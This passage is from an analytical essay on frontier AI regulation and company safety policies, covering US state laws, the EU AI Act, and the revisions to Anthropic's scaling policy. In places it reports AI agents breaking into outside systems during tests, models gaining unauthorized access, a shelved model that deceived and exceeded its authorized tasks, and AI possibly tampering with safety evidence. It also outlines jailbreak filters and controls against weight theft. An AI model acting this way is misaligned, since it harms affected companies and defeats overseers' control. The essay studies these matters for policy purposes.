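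The state fines are small for companies of this size. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the same company could owe $1.5 billion. A state fine would still establish publicly that a company broke its own safety rules, and someone suing the company later could use that finding. But it would do little to deter a company that stands to earn far more by releasing a model a few weeks early.

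### Who can reject an assessment

All three state laws make large developers follow their own frameworks, but none lets an official reject a risk assessment because its conclusion is wrong. Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its framework or misleading the public. If the developer tests a model as its framework says, concludes that the risk is acceptable and describes the process honestly, it has complied with the law, even if outside experts disagree with its conclusion.

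EU law lets the Commission reject a provider's risk assessment if it decides that the provider has not adequately assessed or reduced a risk. Signatories of the code also promise to follow their own frameworks.

Under SB 53, frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less do not need a framework, but they must publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents.

SB 1047 would have let a court reject a developer's judgment. The ban on unreasonable risk was the only part of the American bills that would have allowed this, and lawmakers dropped it.

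### The case for disclosure first

The best argument for this approach is that nobody knows yet which rules would work. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that lawmakers should start by requiring transparency, because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. Detailed rules written in 2023 would probably have relied on quick biology tests, which models now pass, but passing them doesn't settle how dangerous a model is. A legislature may need years to correct a law like that, while a company can revise its framework within weeks.

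Disclosure can also improve later rules. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes SB 53 as a way to produce the evidence that future policy will need, and Brookings's *What is California's AI safety law* explains California's choice in similar terms. If all large developers must publish their thresholds and safeguards, regulators can see which practices are common and which companies lag behind. Because SB 53 forbids materially false statements, these publications are more reliable than the voluntary ones that Stelling and colleagues graded.

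This assumes that companies will disclose something informative and that lawmakers will act on it in time, and there are reasons to doubt both. Fines for breaking a framework encourage companies to keep it vague. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying weakened SB 53 and that the state traded away provisions on safety and liability. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that policy has to make companies decide in the public interest.

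*Check Before Launch*, from the center-left think tank Third Way, proposes that the government determine whether frontier models are safe before their release. It notes that the United States already does this for many products that affect health and safety. Such a review answers the objection that disclosure does not stop anyone, but officials may not know what a safe model looks like, a problem Anthropic raised in 2024.

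Bailey's argument therefore depends on how long the first stage lasts. In 2024 Anthropic thought prescriptive rules could begin to make sense perhaps in 2026 or 2027. Disclosure was easier to defend when the dangers were hypothetical. Singer and colleagues now describe some of those dangers as serious and documented, and say California still needs better evaluation and fuller reports of serious incidents.

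Illinois has prepared for possible federal rules. A developer that complies with designated federal requirements would count as complying with the state law, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the framework requirements in the leading federal draft closely follow those of the states, so the draft might not change much.

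### The first tests of enforcement

New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect by December 2026, so only California's and the EU's laws have a record so far. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident did not reach the threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

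The wording of SB 53 makes this understandable. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody can easily fall outside both definitions.

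SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly, covering any case in which a model acted on its own, other than at a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed whether the Hugging Face break-in met that condition, but it could not have argued that the break-in was exempt because nobody was injured. The narrower wording defeats much of the purpose of incident reporting, which is to learn from accidents before one kills someone.

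European reporting also has gaps. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but GovAI points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident of May 2026 and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal that June.

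LawAI attributes this partly to legal uncertainty over one definition. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but it cannot broaden the Act's scope. CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns in *Toward a Federal Framework* that seemingly small disagreements over definitions have often delayed legislation. In this case, they have also weakened laws that passed.

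The Commission gained its main enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, allowing it to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines. It may not be able to use these powers in cases like those GovAI describes, in which agents broke out of test environments and into other companies.

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests. It exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, and several of the agents were running in internal tests. If this reading is right, a developer could cause serious damage in Europe with a model it never sells, and the Commission could do nothing about it under the Act.

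The Commission can also cite the Act in reply. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The first argument is weaker because the exclusion seems to refer to planned trials, and the developers never meant their agents to reach real systems. The second is stronger for a model that was already on sale in Europe or went on sale later, since its provider clearly has duties under Article 55. The lawyers' reading is much harder to rule out for a model that a company has only ever used internally.

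## The first triggered safeguards and the end of Anthropic's promise to pause

The American state laws mainly require a large developer to follow its own framework, so their effect depends on what the developer does when a model may have reached one of the framework's thresholds, and on how easily it can rewrite the framework. Most of the evidence on both comes from Anthropic. In May 2025 the company switched on stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that a new model had reached its biological-weapons threshold. Nine months later it dropped its promise that it would pause if it could not make its models safe enough.

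### A threshold Anthropic could not rule out

A model would reach the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to show that each major new model was well below this threshold. If it could not, it would treat the model as having reached it.

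Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the capability threshold for ASL-3 safeguards not to need them. But the model had improved at tasks used as proxies for weapons work, so the company decided to have those safeguards ready for its next top model even if tests had not yet shown they were necessary.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), that next model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some of these tasks. Some outside testers also found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic could no longer show that Opus 4 was under the threshold, though none of this proved that it was over it. Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, with the older ASL-2 safeguards.

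### What Anthropic switched on

The main protection against misuse was a set of filters. These are separate language models that read users' requests and the main model's answers as they appear, and block a narrow range of harmful content. At first the filters covered only biological weapons. Anthropic described prohibited, borderline and harmless uses, generated examples of each, and trained the filters to tell them apart.

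The filters were meant to stop "universal" jailbreaks, which reliably get around a model's protections across many questions. Experts had told Anthropic that making such a weapon takes a long time and often fails, so an attacker would need help repeatedly, and a single leaked fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin, would matter much less. To catch jailbreaks the filters missed, Anthropic monitored past conversations, paid outsiders who reported jailbreaks, and watched black markets for people selling them. When it found one, it could have an AI write many variations and train the filters on those. Vetted organizations could get exemptions for legitimate research.

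The other half of ASL-3 protects the model's weights from theft. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* mentions more than 100 security controls. For example, employees need a second person's approval to access the weights. The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights take up one terabyte, a thief copying them out at one gigabyte per second would need about 17 minutes. At one megabyte per second, the theft would take more than 11 days, which gives the company much longer to notice. Anthropic described its first version of this control as preliminary.

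ASL-3 security does not cover theft of model weights by governments that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with comparable resources, or employees with privileged access to the systems that handle the weights.

Anthropic has not published the total cost. It reported that the filters required a "moderate" amount of extra computing and would sometimes block legitimate requests, but it did not say how many. About 5.2% of its employees worked on security, near the bottom of the 5–10% range it had expected to need. In 2026, Anthropic called the costs reasonable.

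### Why acting on doubt mattered

Anthropic's rule in effect placed the burden of proof on the company, though Anthropic also judged whether it had met that burden. Under this rule, Opus 4 had the stronger safeguards from its first day. If Anthropic had instead required proof of danger, it would have released Opus 4 with the weaker safeguards and would probably still have been waiting for that proof in February 2026, because the biological evidence remained ambiguous.

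Acting on doubt makes most sense when the safeguards are cheap. To use invented figures, suppose filters cost $100 million and would prevent $10 billion in harm if the model is dangerous. They are worth buying if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1%. If the only adequate safeguard is a $5 billion pause, the chance has to be above 50%. A company that pauses whenever it is in doubt will therefore sometimes pay far more than its own estimate of the risk justifies.

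Anthropic's safeguards were ready when it launched Opus 4, so the activation did not test whether the company would hold back a finished product rather than break its policy.

Anthropic had also left the next level, ASL-4, mostly undefined. In its first policy, it had promised to define ASL-4 tests before it trained an ASL-3 model. It dropped that promise in March 2025, two months before the activation, explaining that thresholds do not naturally group into levels. A forum post titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared around the time of the launch.

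### The old policy and the new one

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moved many of the strictest measures from the company's own obligations to its recommendations for the industry.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
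|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause training if ASL-3 security is required but not ready; by implication, do the same at higher levels | No general duty to pause; delay promised only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Higher safety levels | ASL-4 safeguards expected at the next thresholds, with details to follow | No ASL-4; developers should make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained |
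| Theft by governments | Protection required, at minimum, for a model that dramatically speeds up AI progress | Recommended for the industry; Anthropic promises research projects on the problem |
| Published assessments | Summaries of capability and safeguards reports when it releases a model | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some internal models |
| Future safety work | Whatever the next level requires | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public, non-binding goals |
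| Careless rivals | A footnote allows weaker safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold without equivalent protection | An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations |

Anthropic still promises to maintain safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons, whatever other companies do. The new text no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons, and it adds a threshold for models that could sabotage the organizations that rely on them. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a minor revision with the same main sections, took effect on 2 April.

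Once a model could replace an entry-level researcher, the old policy would also have required Anthropic to show that it had reduced the risk from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. The new policy's only research threshold is much higher, at the point where a model could double the pace of AI progress.

### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

A Risk Report has to describe the dangers Anthropic considered, the evidence about each model, the safeguards and the risk that remains. It also has to explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

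The reports also cover some internal models. If Anthropic starts using a model internally that could pose significantly more risk than its public ones, it has to discuss the model publicly within 30 days. This is an improvement for the same reason that the state laws' rules on internal use are.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already create much of the danger, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too. When Anthropic thinks the industry-wide risk is high, it must compare its safeguards with its rivals' and describe what it has done to seek regulation.

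Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if the report covers a model above the new research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether these conditions are met. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they see a nearly complete version of the report. They can publish their criticisms, apart from confidential details. METR's critical review of the first report was voluntary.

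The Roadmap is meant to get safety work done inside the company. One goal is to build a method that finds jailbreaks better than the hundreds of people in Anthropic's reward program combined. Another is to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, including suspicious behavior by employees or models. Anthropic can change the goals, but says it will try not to weaken them just because it cannot meet them.

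Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the rewriting, thinks goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. In his account, the ASL-3 deadline brought many teams together to make the model harder to jailbreak, but preparation for ASL-4 had much less urgency because nobody saw a realistic way to meet that standard in time.

That is a plausible description of how companies work. But the old requirements came from a judgment about what would keep the risk low, while the new ones depend partly on what Anthropic can manage. If the danger grows faster than the company's abilities, Anthropic could meet every Roadmap goal and still be running an unacceptable risk.

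### Promises that depend on rivals

The appendix on competitors describes three situations:

1. **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has, or will soon have, a model above the research threshold, and clear evidence that no rival will have one soon. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release until it has one or no longer has a significant lead.
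2. **Every relevant rival is careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments. It will then match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can.
3. **One rival has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

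These promises do not cover the most likely problem, a close race in which at least one company is careless. They also reverse the rule Anthropic followed in 2025, when uncertainty about Opus 4 led to stronger safeguards. Under the appendix, the promise to delay does not apply if Anthropic is uncertain about its rivals, and companies reveal little about their unreleased models. Karnofsky himself expected these promises to do only modest good or harm as written.

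### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic gave three reasons for ending its promise to pause. The evidence had been too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act. American politics had moved toward competitiveness and away from regulation. And the safeguards Anthropic had imagined for higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND, whose security levels Anthropic uses, considers the highest level "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from national security agencies.

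Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to comply with it easily, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose. According to Karnofsky, the company's leadership thought there was a reasonable probability that models would reach the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no way to protect those models from governments by then without pausing, perhaps for several years, or accepting restrictions with much the same effect.

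Karnofsky's other main argument is about honesty. If staff had concluded that a model was over one of the higher thresholds, the old policy would have required a very costly pause. He said he had felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. GovAI's analysis also describes this pressure as a perverse incentive.

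This is a good objection to letting a company decide when its own expensive rule applies. Any threshold with serious consequences, including a legal one, creates the same pressure. Anthropic reduced the pressure by removing the consequence. The alternative is to have someone else, such as an outside regulator, decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

### Would a pause by one company lower the risk?

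Anthropic's central argument is that the world faces the combined risk from all developers, so a careful company that stops while others continue could leave everyone less safe. The effect of stopping depends on how much the risk from the other developers then rises.

Suppose Anthropic's models carry 4 points of risk and its rivals' models carry 6, for a total of 10. These numbers are invented, and adding them is reasonable only if each risk is small. If Anthropic stops completely, its 4 points disappear, so the total falls unless the rivals' risk rises by at least 4 points, or about two-thirds.

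| Effect of the pause on rivals | Anthropic | Rivals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Rivals become more cautious | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| No effect | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Risk rises by 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Risk rises by 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Risk rises by 6 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

If Anthropic paused, the risk from its rivals could rise because dangerous users switch to their models, or because Anthropic's former customers fund faster development there. Anthropic might also do less safety research and have less influence on policy. But rivals might feel less pressure to hurry, or governments might treat the pause as a warning.

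Anthropic's case for ending its promise to pause is strongest for misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon can try another company's model, so a pause might move most of that risk to rivals instead of removing it. The case is weaker for the danger that Anthropic's own models sabotage its research or escape its control. That danger doesn't move to a rival when users switch models, although a rival might build a similar model sooner or less carefully.

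There is very little evidence about the size of the effect. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears had not yet arisen, so there was no lone pause to study. Rivals do seem to respond to what Anthropic does. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and some companies later added filters against biological weapons like those in ASL-3. But publishing a document or adding a filter is a much smaller sacrifice than going several months without a new model, so this is weak evidence of whether anyone would copy a pause. Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind the frontier would see another company's pause as an opportunity, but he did not name them or estimate how much more risk they would create.

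This evidence supports keeping some freedom to continue, since a pause could backfire. It does not show that a pause usually would. Even if Anthropic lost market share, the pause would backfire only if rivals added more risk than Anthropic had removed.

The argument also works for every other company. A rival can treat Anthropic's 4 points as fixed and decide that stopping alone would achieve nothing. If every company reasons this way, the total stays at 10, while a joint pause would cut it to zero while it lasted. Anthropic accepts this and says the best solution is for third parties to govern all frontier developers. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, reply that Anthropic should then push much harder for strong regulation, and that its efforts fall short of what its own argument implies.

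### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic told the British government in 2023 that it was "unilaterally adopting" its policy. The first version allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency. In October 2024 the company widened the exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones and posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

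Williams and Freund correctly conclude that the promise to pause had been conditional in principle, but the condition was in a footnote and required a rival to cross a threshold first. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is now willing to cross one first, so the change is much larger than moving the footnote into the main text.

Anthropic employees had encouraged people to read the promise as firm. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, scolding a critic who doubted that the policy made clear when the company would pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Hubinger answered that he had meant only that the policy stated clear lines, not that the lines could never change.

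Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new version, conceded that the early text and many employees' statements had made the promises sound much more ironclad than they were, and that this deserved criticism. He also said staff could see early discussion of something like version 3 in January 2025. The policy that took effect four months later still opened by describing "a public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Outsiders who relied on this commitment did not know the company was already considering a different approach.

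Another critic, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argued that Anthropic had used the promise to dismiss its critics and recruit people worried about safety. He said the company had also used it to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment. On regulation, he replied that the commitments were supposed to show that such rules worked, which would have made them easier to turn into law.

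Mowshowitz and Habryka think a company should face consequences for breaking a promise, even when it has good reasons, but they do not think Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would. Habryka called the old policy obviously unworkable, and Mowshowitz credited the company with announcing the change before it had to break the rule. Mowshowitz now wants Anthropic to describe its plans as intentions instead of commitments, and expects it to release new models under almost any conditions. He has promised to admit he was wrong if it ever undertakes a long and costly pause.

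This criticism bears directly on the collective-action argument. If only joint restraint can lower the risk, companies and governments have to believe one another's promises, and Anthropic has made its own promises harder to believe.

Chris Painter of METR, also quoted by Mowshowitz, raised a different worry, that without a sharp threshold to give people a moment to object, danger may rise gradually from one report to the next, with no single result alarming enough to make anyone stop.

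### From a negative view to a more positive one

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy, mainly because dropping the promise made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it, partly because they had never thought the company was likely to pause.

They compared three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would have left it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the footnote when the time came, which would have tempted it to claim that its models added little risk. The third option was to drop the promise openly and publish more about its models. They preferred the third, and thought the reports on internal models went beyond anything other companies did in a structured way.

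They still feared that other companies would weaken their promises without publishing more in return. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause. This only weakly supports their prediction, because OpenAI had added its clause about rivals almost a year before Anthropic's change.

Williams and Freund also thought that Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on anyone else. It could have guaranteed a minimum staff or budget for the Roadmap's goals, or required the board's approval before releasing any model above a set capability level. Both would be far less of a burden than a pause, so the fear of falling behind careless rivals is a poor reason to leave them out.

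## Thresholds reached and models held back, July to December 2026

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it kept a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. On 10 November 2026 it told investors it had met this threshold. Its policy did not require it to stop anything, but on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the training of its next model. OpenAI had already shelved a finished model in September.

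### Two tests for automated research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Its research threshold could cover fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic applies it only to AI research, where current models are probably strongest and progress is easier to measure. Faster AI research could also bring on all the other dangers sooner. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models pass a replacement test or AI progress passes a doubling test.

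Models pass the replacement test if they could do the work of all the company's research scientists and research engineers for at most five times what those employees cost. If the employees cost $1 billion a year (an invented figure), models that could do their work for $5 billion a year or less would pass.

The doubling test concerns the pace of progress across models. For the test to be met, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. The pace must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

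Because gains in AI multiply, progress that is "twice as fast" squares the yearly gain instead of doubling it. In the policy's example, a developer uses three times as much computing power each year and its methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold yearly gain. At twice that pace, it would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). An 18-fold gain would be only about 1.3 times the normal pace.

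The example also shows why doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. AI researchers can improve methods, but they can't easily make the supply of chips grow faster. If computing power still triples each year, an 81-fold gain would require methods to become 27 times as efficient in one year, which ordinarily takes three years.

### Just under two in August

Anthropic's August Risk Report covered the models it had on 15 July. By then, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's production software. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's clearest tests could no longer register improvements, so the company had to rely more on indirect signs of progress. Anthropic said these suggested that AI had made its research significantly faster, but by "less than a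 factor of 2".

The private version was less certain than the public one, which gave a firm upper limit. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two.

They learned this because METR had read the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. The two judgments are compatible because an early warning is only useful if it comes before the danger. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found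 the February report's case for a "very low" risk inadequate.

METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's own indicators. In the policy's example, this would mean a yearly gain of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold, a difference too small for anyone to detect when measuring AI progress. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that compares Anthropic's various statements.

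METR published a broader study of Anthropic's research on the same day. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.) The estimate applies to "well specified tasks" (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026), so progress on messier work may be slower.

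A range centered near two cannot show whether the pace has passed two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from the published study and the wording of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing personally, and had not worked on the study or seen the unredacted version.

### What the evaluators could publish

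METR's access to Anthropic improved during the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) could use only the internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it made no redactions. For the November study, METR's researchers could also examine internal data and interview staff.

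But Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say when those conclusions depended on redacted material. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers speed up.

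That concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research could make the danger worse. But redaction also lets the company under review decide how much of the evidence other researchers can check. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access could test METR's interpretation without revealing the evidence to rivals.

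### Three answers in nine days

In late October Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing, then amended it twice. In between, it released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card, its version of a model card. The statements about the threshold concern different questions, although they seem to contradict one another.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What it assessed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
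| 14 August | Risk Report | Anthropic's models on 15 July | Acceleration of less than a factor of 2 |
| 2 November | First amendment to the prospectus | The near future | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review | Anthropic's models on 15 July | Low risk, but the threshold had plausibly been crossed |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | One model | Threshold not met, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
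| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Expected future models and the overall rate of progress | Threshold met |

The policy allows both of the last two answers. Anthropic did not think Mythos 5.2 was close to replacing its research staff, so the model did not meet the replacement test. The doubling test depends on the company's overall pace, and Anthropic can meet it by expecting a doubling it has not yet observed. In the second amendment, Anthropic based its decision on expectations "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

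Anthropic has a good reason to count expectations. In the first version of the prospectus, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. A week later it added that this had already happened. If the pace doubled on 1 January, each new model took three months to train and test, and the company wanted results from two models before trusting the trend (all invented figures), it would recognize the doubling at the end of June. By then, in the policy's example, it would have made a ninefold gain, which used to take a year.

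The drawback is that outsiders can check a forecast much less easily than a measurement, so the earlier a company makes this kind of decision, the more the public has to take its word for it. METR could recalculate the acceleration in the August report. But Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept some material out of METR's study, including the report's forecasts of how future models would perform. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

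Anthropic writes its own thresholds and decides whether it has met them. In this case it decided that it had, which fits Holden Karnofsky's argument that a company will be more honest about its thresholds if crossing one does not force it to pause. This does not show that Anthropic would have decided the same way if doing so had required a long pause. Anthropic disclosed the decision in a prospectus, where companies have legal reasons to mention every serious risk. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages two days later.

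Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons is a less reassuring example. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that in August Anthropic acknowledged its models might significantly help such groups but concluded that they did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic might have had to conclude that they did. There may be good reasons for the change, though, since the old wording was vague.

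### What Anthropic had to do next

The policy lists five measures for a company that has met the research threshold, none of which is a pause: research on stronger security, central records of AI development, systematic tests of its models' alignment, a better internal search for jailbreaks, and Risk Reports with outside review. A footnote adds that the list only summarizes commitments made elsewhere in the policy, and several of them are Roadmap goals that Anthropic can change.

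Outside review is the firmest of the five, but it may not apply yet. It is required only when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the research threshold. Anthropic could argue that no existing model qualifies, because the November decision was based on future models and it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. It could still ask for a review voluntarily, as it has before. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027.

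Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. It thinks a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing its models. The argument should also show that neither the developer's own employees, including the chief executive, nor the models themselves could cause one. Since AI may have done much of the research behind the argument, the developer should consider whether AI has tampered with the evidence. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to meeting these standards on its own. Its policy therefore allows a company to continue after reaching the threshold, even if the company falls short of what Anthropic thinks safety requires.

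### The delay announced on 30 November

Anthropic had already paused some training that summer and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy after its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

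The November announcement included two measures that some headlines conflated. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph announcing the delay, which gives the reason as a higher standard of security and alignment. Amodei denied that an incident had prompted the delay, and he did not mention the research threshold in that paragraph.

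Neither measure stops Anthropic from training models internally. Pretraining is only the first stage of training, so the company can still use reinforcement learning to improve models that have finished it. The delay applies to only one model. Anthropic already had an unreleased model from November that scored higher on its capability index than any model it sold.

Amodei also announced a new rule that assumes frontier training will continue. When Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The wait is an experiment, and is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei thinks might be appropriate for a general rule. If the pace of progress has doubled, as much progress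 now happens in two weeks as used to happen in four.

Anthropic also gave up some research capacity. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. This may slow the company more than the delay does, since reassigned staff cannot simply make up the lost research in January.

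It is hard to know how much the six-week delay set Anthropic back. Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a sham, an employee would probably expose it. Anthropic could answer the question by letting an independent evaluator compare its use of computing power before and during the delay.

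Investors did not seem worried. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though this is weak evidence that investors approved of the delay. Nolan notes weekend rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, which may also have affected the price. Investors' reaction to a short delay is also a poor guide to how they would respond to a year-long pause.

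If Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the delay. But Amodei's paragraph contains no measurable standard for the security or alignment it wants, so outsiders will struggle to judge whether the company has restarted too soon. The September criteria for reassigned teams at least gave employees a definite condition to meet.

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The decision tested whether a company would hold back a finished product, which the launch of Claude Opus 4 had not done. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble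 staying within its authorized tasks.

The thresholds in OpenAI's published framework cover capabilities, so the company seems to have applied a separate standard to the model's behavior. That standard worked because testers could observe the problem in a particular model and OpenAI could respond by not selling it. The research threshold could not work this way because Anthropic was trying to judge the speed of its whole research program, which it could not fix by withdrawing one model.

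The decision is encouraging evidence that AI companies do not always give in to commercial pressure. But it only briefly delayed a new flagship, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A later model might pass the same tests because it is better aligned or because it is better at hiding deception, and outsiders cannot tell which from OpenAI's decision to release it.

### Whether keeping a model internal is safe

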